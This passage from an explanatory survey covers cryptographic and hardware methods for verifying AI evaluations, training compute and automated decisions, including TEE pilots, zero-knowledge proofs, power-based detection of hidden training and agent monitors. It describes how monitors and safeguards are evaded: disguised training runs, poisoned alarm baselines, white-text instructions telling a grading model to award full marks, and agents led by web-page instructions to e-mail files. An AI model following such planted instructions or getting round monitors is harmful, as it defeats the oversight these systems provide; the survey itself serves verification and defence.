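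Two years later, in August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations that involved real secrets, both of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first of their kind for a proprietary frontier-class model. AVERI, the auditing institute behind the AI Assurance Levels, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

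Both evaluations ran on Google's cloud, and the AILuminate run used a single H100 with Intel TDX. OpenMined's PySyft software collected the encrypted files and ran nothing until both sides had approved the code. But the program that runs a model can contain trade secrets too. Even a secret design is built from public elementary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. PySyft therefore lets a developer black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot copy the questions.

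The Gemini pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or hold it to the list. Google told AVERI about this limitation in advance, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders could not rebuild the sealed operating system and confirm its hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

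Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the evidence. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to defeat a TEE, but in this pilot AVERI also had to trust some of Google's code and its verification service. The arrangement protected the questions well against an engineer accidentally logging them, but less well against a company determined to steal them.

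The technical report gives no scores. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's replies themselves, so anyone relying on a score would have to trust their grading, whereas in Attestable Audits the TEE calculates the result. The procedure in the report also ended when the TEE shut down and had no equivalent of Attestable Audits' fourth step, so a Gemini customer could not use it to check that the tested model was the one in service.

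Even so, outside organisations trusted the system with real secrets, so this counts as a pilot on the readiness scale, while Attestable Audits is still a laboratory prototype. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same distinction between the 2026 evaluations and the 2024 trial.

Other institutions are working on the idea. MLCommons has used Google's sealed machines to test encrypted medical-imaging models through its MedPerf platform, which is close to what the hospital needs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, so reusable contracts and code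 might speed up the next evaluation more than a faster chip would.

### Models too large for one sealed GPU

Flash Lite is the lightest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. A model with two trillion weights of 16 bits each would fill four terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 50 H100s, and running the model would take more memory. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would reduce that to 13, but then the evaluator would be testing the compressed copy.

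A model spread over many GPUs has to pass intermediate results between them for every token. Each link must be encrypted and each machine attested, since one unprotected machine could expose its share of the weights. OpenMined and its partners identified another problem in 2024: the timing of messages between GPUs might also reveal something about the model's design. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs at once. An evaluation across many servers was still the next milestone for Trask and colleagues in 2026.

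A single sealed GPU could load the weights in segments, as FlashProve does, but each segment would have to cross the encrypted link that Schambach and colleagues found to be the bottleneck. The delay might be tolerable for a test with short answers, where one pass over the weights can serve a large batch of questions. Loading the weights this way would be far too slow for a chat service, which needs a new pass for every token it generates.

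### Attacks on sealed hardware

All these designs fail if someone can break the TEE, and researchers have done so repeatedly. TEE.fail, the physical attack described earlier, came from a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that it extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because they rely on the processor's TEE. An attacker could run AI work with no protection while the attestation still looked genuine.

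Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on servers with an older type of memory. In its 2025 statement on *TEE.fail*, Intel acknowledged that the new research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. Intel maintained that it does not promise its products will resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD responded in the same way.

DDRop, another attack from 2026, also needs physical access. It affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and a version of Intel SGX, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two software attacks on AMD SEV-SNP. Both expose data, and Mior also lets the host change memory contents and forge attestation reports. These two attacks are harder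 to dismiss as out of scope, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a dishonest host's software.

Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that even when a TEE's chip is sound, a customer can verify that the TEE is genuine and still send encrypted data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A confidential evaluation sends both sides' secrets over attested connections, so its designers would have to show that those connections cannot be diverted.

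Physical attacks weaken the argument that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to cheat, because a company that owns the building can open its own servers. If it also owns the model under test, as Google did, it has a motive to do so, since it could read the questions or forge a good score. A guarded room would help only if neither side controlled it. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* also discussed enclosures that record any attempt to open them.

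Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several manufacturers. If the results agree, an attacker would have had to break every TEE to fake the score. But each one would hold the weights and the questions, so breaking any of them would expose both. Using several TEEs is therefore better when an honest score is the main concern, but a single well-guarded TEE is better when secrecy matters more.

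### Scores backed by zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on chip makers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show how to use them for test scores across many kinds of model. The developer commits to the weights, proves the model's answer to every question, and publishes the proofs with the answers so that anyone can count how many are right. To keep the answers private as well, the developer can produce one more proof that all the others are valid and the total is correct.

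Hiding the answers can hide uneven performance. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a good overall score but is much more accurate for white men than for other people. An outsider could discover this from the full set of answers but not from the overall score alone.

A customer can later tie the score to the service by challenging the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the same committed weights. South and colleagues also recognised that the developer can answer first and prove afterwards, as FlashProve now does. But their system was practical only for small models. They demonstrated it on classifiers of handwritten digits, for which the full set of proofs took less than 100 MB, and on a small copy of GPT-2 with a sample of programming problems, where each token needed its own proof.

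Faster provers have since removed much of that limit. FlashProve's single-token proofs suit multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. At its published speed for full-length requests in batches of 24, proving 500 such answers from the 400-billion-weight Maverick model would take about 78 minutes and cost about $4 at the GPU price assumed earlier. The proofs would take up 9.4 GB, and checking them on one processor thread would take about three hours. FlashProve is now a realistic alternative to a TEE for a test like Schnabl and colleagues' MMLU run, provided it supports the model.

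But the developer has to see the questions to produce the proofs. An evaluator could wait to send them until the developer had committed to its weights, so that the developer could not train that model on the test. The developer could still train its next model on them, so the evaluator would need new questions each time. This is practical when questions are easy to write, but not for a reserve set that experts spent months preparing, or for questions about biological weapons that a government wants to keep classified.

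In principle, the two sides could combine the methods by running the prover inside a TEE. The TEE would hide the questions from the developer, and the proof would support the score. An attacker who broke the TEE could steal the questions or the weights, but could not fake the committed model's answers.

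## Proving how a model was trained and how much computing it used

A test score describes only the finished model. The hospital may also want to know what data the developer trained it on, and whether that data included the test scans. Regulators want to check the developer's count of the computation used in training, because legal thresholds are based on it.

### Why training is harder to prove

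A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model answers a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the software works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The optimiser then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a proof of one training step covers about three times as much multiplication as a proof of the forward pass alone.

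The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including the gradients computed in the backward pass. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover works through one layer at a time.

Large training runs have 100,000 steps or more. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a prover from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by current standards. At that speed, one machine would need almost three years to prove 100,000 steps.

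A large model does not fit on one machine. Thousands of GPUs each hold part of it and exchange results at every step, so a complete proof has to cover those exchanges as well as each GPU's computation.

Rounding also causes more trouble in training than in inference. Provers usually work with scaled whole numbers, and a single update may be too small to change a weight. With a scale of 1,000, an update of 0.0004 becomes 0.4, which rounds down to zero. A thousand such updates should raise a weight from 0.731 to 1.131, but the whole-number model would leave it at 0.731.

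### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, presented ZkAudit, the first system to connect all the stages, from a committed dataset through training to an audit result that anyone can check. It works in four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every training example.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the model sees the examples. A developer who could choose the order might use it to steer what the model learns.
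3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for each batch. It then publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program. The developer runs the program on the committed data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof.

To keep small updates from disappearing, ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down. This change alone raised the accuracy of three image classifiers by about 10 to 11 percentage points. ZkAudit also uses a finer scale, but this slows proving because each doubling of the scale doubles the size of the lookup tables. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds at either scale.

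Models trained this way were nearly as accurate as models trained normally. One learned to sort photographs of skin into 23 diseases and was right 38.5 per cent of the time, against 39.0 per cent with ordinary arithmetic. The largest gap, 0.7 points, was on pictures of flowers. (Neither version of the skin model would be good enough for the hospital.)

The team then priced several audits:

| Question | What the developer has to prove | Cost |
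|---|---|---|
| Is the recommender hiding a film? Answer to within 5 percentage points | 600 sampled results | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 14,979 sampled results | $10.59 |
| Did the developer train on a copyrighted image? | A comparison with all 1,020 training images | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs had been different? | Two complete training runs | $8,456 |

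The second row costs 25 times as much as the first because being five times as precise requires a sample 25 times as large. The 42 cents cannot include the proof that the developer trained the model as stated, since the last row implies that proving one run of the film recommender costs about $4,200. These prices are estimates. The team trained the models in full but calculated the cost of the training proofs from the time individual steps took and the price of cloud computers.

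All the models were very small. The image classifiers were versions of MobileNet v2, which was designed for phones and has about 3.5 million weights at its standard size. The team fine-tuned these classifiers instead of training them from scratch, and trained the film recommender on data from 6,040 users. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is 0.07 per cent of what an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit, but such a company would want to check a far larger model.

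ZkAudit reveals the model's design but not its weights, and it cannot detect data poisoning that happened before the developer committed to the data. The copyright audit compares numerical features of the images, so it is only as good as the similarity test the two sides choose.

### Proving less about larger models

Later systems could handle language models because they proved less of the training. VeriLoRA covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one GPU.

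Checking those proofs is slow too. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves, verification took 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving, so checking that three-day proof would take between ten and 21 hours. A newer system called VFT takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step on two to four GPUs, and its proofs take less than 0.2 seconds to check. It can also fold the proofs of all the steps into one certificate. The comparison gives no model size for VFT, so it does not show how much faster VFT is.

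Other systems prove narrower claims or use different evidence. AFTUNE keeps hardware-backed records of fine-tuning, so its users must again trust a chip maker. ZKPROV covers the origin of the training data, which may be enough for a hospital that mainly wants to know whether the developer used an approved set of patient records. VeriDP proves that the developer followed a privacy rule by limiting how much each record could influence a training step and adding the promised amount of random noise. It has handled models with up to 11.2 million weights, and memory is its main limit.

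In Liang and colleagues' design, which leaves out the training steps, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. The auditor could also compare the losses for two groups of people, or ask for the loss on one particular document, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model saw the document in training. The computing needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but this is the time for the main operations measured separately, not for a complete proof.

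Like the methods in the previous section, this one proves test results. A developer who had stolen the weights could produce the same proof as the developer who trained them, so the proof is not evidence of how much computation the training took.

### Proof-of-learning and why it failed

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an older method that does not use cryptographic proofs. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A verifier with access to all of this reruns the training for a few intervals and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. The verifier has to accept small differences because machines round numbers differently.

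Those gaps made it possible to cheat the scheme. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed that someone who had only the final weights could invent a training history and adjust the data until every rerun came close enough to pass, with less work than honest training. Fang and colleagues found another weakness in 2023. The verifier saved effort by rerunning only the intervals in which the weights had changed most, so a cheat could carry out a few large updates honestly and make up the rest.

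Both attacks work because the developer produces all the evidence and can do so after training. A better scheme would have to lock the record during training and include something the developer did not write.

### A design for frontier training

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a scheme with both features. It would work as follows:

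1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training procedure, including the model's design and its random seeds.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer carries out one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes these hashes as a chain. Taps on the network cables, which the auditor owns, hash the data that passes between the machines.
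4. The auditor picks a step, one of its results and some random entries in that result. The developer reloads the weights for that step, reruns it, and proves that the entries match the published hashes and follow from the committed inputs.

The taps are meant to prevent the kind of forgery that defeated proof-of-learning. Without them, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place. A cheaper version of the design replaces the taps with network cards that sign their own records, but the auditor has to trust the cards' maker.

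Unlike earlier provers, this one would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs carried out. It therefore couldn't use Freivalds' test for matrix products, because the two sides of the test add numbers in different orders and a correctly computed result could fail. Instead, it would recompute individual entries of the product. Each entry takes thousands of multiplications, and each multiplication and addition requires about 90 equations.

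To keep this practical, the auditor samples 4,605 entries from a matrix that may have tens of millions. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. If 0.1 per cent are false, the chance is about 1 per cent. If one in a million is false, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

#### Counting the computation

The same records can enforce a limit on computation. Let *f* be the number of operations in one step, which follows from the specification. Each step proof then carries a running total,

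*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *f*

and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once *F* exceeds the limit it declared at the start.

A developer who used more computation than that would have to hide the excess. If it trained for extra steps, the taps would record more exchanges between machines than the chain of hashes accounts for. A larger model would have weights that did not fit the committed specification. If the developer used twice as much data as it had declared, half the training steps would contain examples from outside the committed dataset. One random check would miss this half the time, and seven would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the challenges needed to enforce a compute limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

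The total counts computing only from the committed weights onward, so it leaves out any earlier training. The proof of the opening step does not by itself show that those weights were untrained. An auditor would also want evidence that they came from an agreed random seed, because otherwise a developer could train a model in secret and declare only the final part of the run.

#### What the estimates rest on

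The cost estimates are for a $100 million training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeat exactly | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Assumes a faster routine than the one tested, which slowed training by 1.6–3.3% |
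| Answering the auditor's challenges | About $326,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Storing weights | About $50,000 a year | Calculated for the most recent 100 steps |

Together these come to about $2–10 million. This total is an estimate, because nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months if researchers make coordinated progress on 13 open problems.

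The backward pass is the riskiest of these. No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, and the paper's target is a model with only a million weights. A fundamental obstacle to proving the backward pass would mean redesigning the protocol.

The slowdown may also be larger in a real run than in the test, which did not include tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs split each layer between them. Making the data exchanges between these GPUs repeat exactly with existing software reduces the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 per cent, although the team expects that a custom routine could avoid most of this loss.

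The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres, all of which frontier developers use. It also has to allow for genuine hardware errors. At the rates that large data centres report, a run of this size would have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, and someone cheating could try to pass off false entries as hardware errors too.

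### Why another estimate is 500,000 times the cost of training

The usual figure for comparison comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as putting the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, the overhead for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

The older estimate assumes the methods of the time, which prove the whole computation, while the newer design would prove almost none of it. By the newer design's own figures, proving every operation in a single training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about 170 years. Sampling the entries reduces this to about seven hours and $14,000. At that rate, proving all 100,000 steps would still cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the training. The suggested plan therefore examines ten steps from end to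 end and makes about 10,600 smaller checks elsewhere.

So most of the saving comes from checking less, and the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a developer falsified one of 100,000 training steps. Checking 10,000 random steps would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for a limit on computation, since one extra step would not break it, but it would matter a great deal if the developer had promised never to train on a particular document.

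### Looking for training that nobody declared

All of these methods start from a run the developer has declared. They would not stop a state that had agreed to limit AI training from secretly doing a larger run elsewhere. Physical measurements can provide some evidence of hidden work without the operator's help.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The optimiser update is the easiest part of training to recognise, because the GPU is moving data then and briefly draws less power.

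They also disguised the training in four ways, which generally slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, except when the fourth mixed LoRA updates with decoy inference. The detection rate then fell to 48 to 88 per cent, but adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised it to at least 98 per cent.

An inspector cannot anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the GPU's supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among inference, usually within about three seconds, though the hidden model was small, with 168 million weights. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each with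 its own monitor, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

An attacker can also sabotage the recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. With those 90 seconds included, the monitor missed every sample from a run in which training and inference shared the GPU, and it still raised no alarm on permitted work. It also continued to flag ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem.

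In practice, an inspector might be able to meter only the power supply to a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in simulation whether such readings could reveal a training run. In a large run, thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

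The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods from the detector, which still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day. In small training experiments, the disguise roughly doubled the computation needed to get an equally good model, and at its strongest more than tripled it. These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, with no measurements from a real one. Other work with a similar rhythm could also trigger the detector.

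### Proving that memory is empty

Hidden training requires memory to store the model's weights, so an inspector could also ask the operator to prove that the machines' memory contains nothing secret. The inspector sends a random seed, and the machine uses it to fill its entire memory with values that each depend on earlier ones. The inspector then requests the values at random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in memory would be missing some of the values and could not recompute them before the deadline.

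*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces software for this purpose back to 2010. Until 2019, all such protocols assumed that the machine could not get help from another computer during the test. Later protocols time each reply to rule out help from far away.

The company Amodo Design is trying to do this with AI hardware. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* sets a deadline of one millisecond. The test server's main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the program arranges the values to make replacing a missing one take at least 65,536 hashes. On a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, an early version erased an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

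The figures for AI servers are estimates based on hashing speeds measured on an H200 machine. Filling the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Filling its disks as well could bring the total to more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. The operator would have to wipe every connected machine at the same time, because otherwise it could move hidden data from one to another. Amodo expects up to a gigabyte per system to remain unwiped, enough room for a model with a billion 8-bit weights.

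At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Mauricio Baker outlined a way to base verification on memory tests like these, so operators would not have to replace or refit their hardware.

### Watching what leaves the building

A state gains little from hidden training if it cannot get the results out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre through its cables. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later pick some of them and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

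Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of every signal that goes to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that the signals contain hashes and no secrets. The device also rewrites the parts of each message where the operator could hide information, such as its timing and some header fields. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying disks out. The device exists only as a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

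Getting both sides to trust the secure facility is another difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a jointly trusted data centre that would rerun declared work and report only whether it matched. The data centre would need the developer's code, and both sides would have to believe that it could not leak any, which might require new hardware or very strict security.

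### Combining several kinds of evidence

None of these methods alone would satisfy a suspicious rival, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could give separate evidence that a state was complying.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Sealed GPUs are on sale, but physical attacks can defeat them |
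| Network taps | Hashes of the data that machines exchange | Designs for AI data centres; no complete system |
| Physical sensors, with reruns | Power readings to compare with the declared work | Laboratory prototypes on single GPUs; simulations of whole sites |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Needs no new technology; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Needs no new technology; skilled liars could defeat it |
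| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources | Already in use for other purposes; hard for third parties to check |

Several layers help more when they fail independently. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. But a government that controls the building, its guards and the staff's families might weaken all three at once.

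Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a more optimistic report from Oxford, finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

New chips would take longest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes flexHEG, a system that would monitor what an AI chip was doing and could block work that broke an agreed rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to design, manufacture and install, and that an open design would take longer because several countries would have to agree on it. Cankaya therefore prefers equipment that operators could add to their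 existing machines for less than 10 per cent of the machines' cost. In that plan, zero-knowledge proofs are a fallback until they mature.

Cankaya also raises a problem that better equipment would not solve. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they accepted every excuse, it would deter no one. The parties would need to study ordinary faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate each mismatch.

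Inspections of known sites would not find a data centre that a state had never declared. To find one, Baker and colleagues would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, supplemented by satellite images. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a state might still be able to hide a smaller project.

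## Showing that an automated decision followed its declared rules

A researcher applies to a public agency for a grant. A language model scores her proposal against the agency's criteria, a panel of experts reads the scores, and the agency turns her down. Her appeal does not depend on how the developer trained the model or how much computing it used. It depends on whether the agency followed its own rules in her case. She could ask for evidence that:

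- the agency used the model it had announced
- the model received the approved instructions and criteria
- the model read her proposal as she had submitted it
- every applicant faced the same model and criteria
- nobody changed the scores afterwards

The agency has a reason to keep the model and the detailed criteria secret. Applicants who knew them could tailor their proposals to the model instead of improving their research.

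### From application to appeal

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a proposal from April 2026, would use a TEE to supply this evidence while keeping the model and criteria secret. The process would run as follows:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes hashes of the approved model, criteria, instructions and software in a public log.
2. When the researcher applies, the agency's software hashes her original file. It then removes anything a human reader would not see, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and hashes the cleaned version. It reports what it found instead of deleting it silently.
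3. A TEE loads the model, criteria and instructions and attests to them. It checks the hash of the cleaned proposal, runs the model, and signs a bundle containing the document hashes, the attestation, the time, the scores and the model's reasons.
4. The panel reads the bundle beside the proposal, makes the final decision, and records where it disagrees with the model.
5. On appeal, an independent auditor compares the attestation with the published hashes. The auditor also confirms that the bundle refers to the file the researcher submitted and that the scores have not changed since.

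If every applicant's bundle carries the same hashes, the auditor can also see that everyone faced the same model and criteria.

The weakest step is the cleaning, which happens outside the TEE. An auditor would have to repeat it on the original file to be sure that it had removed nothing legitimate. Even when the cleaning works as designed, it keeps only readable text and section headings, so a proposal whose main result is in a chart could lose that result without anyone breaking the rules.

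The bundle also does not show how many times the agency ran the model. An official who disliked an applicant could run it twice and keep the lower score, unless each numbered application could have only one signed bundle. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved hashes, so the proposal recommends that an independent body hold the list.

The paper describes a design but reports no working version or measurements. It rejects zero-knowledge proofs as too computationally demanding for large language models. FlashProve has since weakened that objection, but its limit of 1,024 tokens would cover less than two pages of a proposal.

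### Evidence that a safety filter ran

A working system exists for a narrower claim, that an AI agent's guardrail is switched on. A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into and comes out of the model and blocks anything unsafe. Many agents have one, but users normally have only the developer's word that it is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts the guardrail in a TEE so that users can check.

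The filter is in a public wrapper program, and the TEE hashes this program when the program loads. The developer then adds its private agent, whose messages and tool calls must all pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE signs a statement containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the question and answer. A user can compute the expected wrapper hash from the public code and compare it with the signed one.

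The team ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and connected it to the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for the evidence. They tested one filter for harmful content and another that checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answer in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
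| Fact-checking filter | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answer in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The paper's headline slowdown of 34 per cent matches the average for the harmful-content test alone. The average across all four rows is 30 per cent. Producing the signed statement took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though this only raised the yearly cost from about $91 to $1,680.

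Jin and colleagues also tested whether the check would detect tampering. It caught all ten attempts to alter the filter's code, all 100 changes to the signed statement and all 100 changes to the answer. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they do not show whether someone could break the TEE, using the attacks described earlier or any others.

The team warns against treating the evidence as proof of safety. The harmful-content filter missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples. Because the filter must be public, a dishonest developer can keep testing against it until harmful answers get through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the private agent run commands that bypass the filter, so the team suggests accepting only written instructions from the developer, not executable code.

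The prototype also called outside services for its models, including the one that judged harmful content. The evidence therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text to a named service and acted on the reply, but not which model produced it. A grant agency could use the same method to show that it had screened every proposal for hidden instructions, preferably by running the screening model inside the TEE.

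### Rules for what an agent may do

A filter applies one fixed test, but an agent may need different permissions for each task. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system in which a planning model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need. A second model then carries out the task. Before each action, a monitor inside the TEE compares the hash of the proposed call with the hash of the next call on the list, and blocks the proposed call if they differ. If the agent tries to follow an instruction on a web page to e-mail a file to a stranger, the monitor blocks the call because it is not on the list.

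In tests with three agent models and simulated tools, the monitor blocked every call that departed from the plan and none that followed it. However, it cannot detect misbehaviour inside a tool. The monitor alone stopped 74 per cent of forbidden operating-system requests, and adding restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. The attestation does not yet directly show that those restrictions were in place.

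Legal rules are harder to check because disclosures can't be matched against an exact list. KNOX uses another language model to judge whether each disclosure complies with the EU's data protection law, GDPR, or the US health privacy law, HIPAA. For example, a hospital's agent may send laboratory results to an insurer for payment, but generally not to a marketing company. The judge model blocked 82 to 100 per cent of the forbidden disclosures and allowed 90 to 96 per cent of the permitted ones, depending on which model the agent used. The TEE can prove which model judged a disclosure, but not that the judgment was correct.

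Most grant criteria are of this second kind. An auditor could check exactly whether an agent rejected a proposal for exceeding the page limit, but would need judgement to decide whether the agent was right to score a proposal low for originality.

### Proofs in everyday compliance work

The teams that run AI models in banks or public agencies rarely include cryptographers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, software that fits zero-knowledge proofs into the routine for developing and running models. It manages the setup, key exchange, proof and check, and can use different proof tools. For each audit, the engineers write down what they want to prove, which tool they chose and what weaknesses they accepted.

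In the paper's example, a bank has to show an auditor that its approved model produced a customer's credit score. The bank supplies a proof, a key for checking it, a commitment to the model, and the root of a Merkle tree of approved inputs. The auditor never sees the model's weights. The team timed the proofs on a desktop computer.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one result |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple formula that weighs each input, on income data | 110 | 0.41 or 0.61 s, depending on the tool |
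| Small neural network on credit data | 7,800 | 0.74 s |
| MobileNet-v2 image classifier, five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 s |

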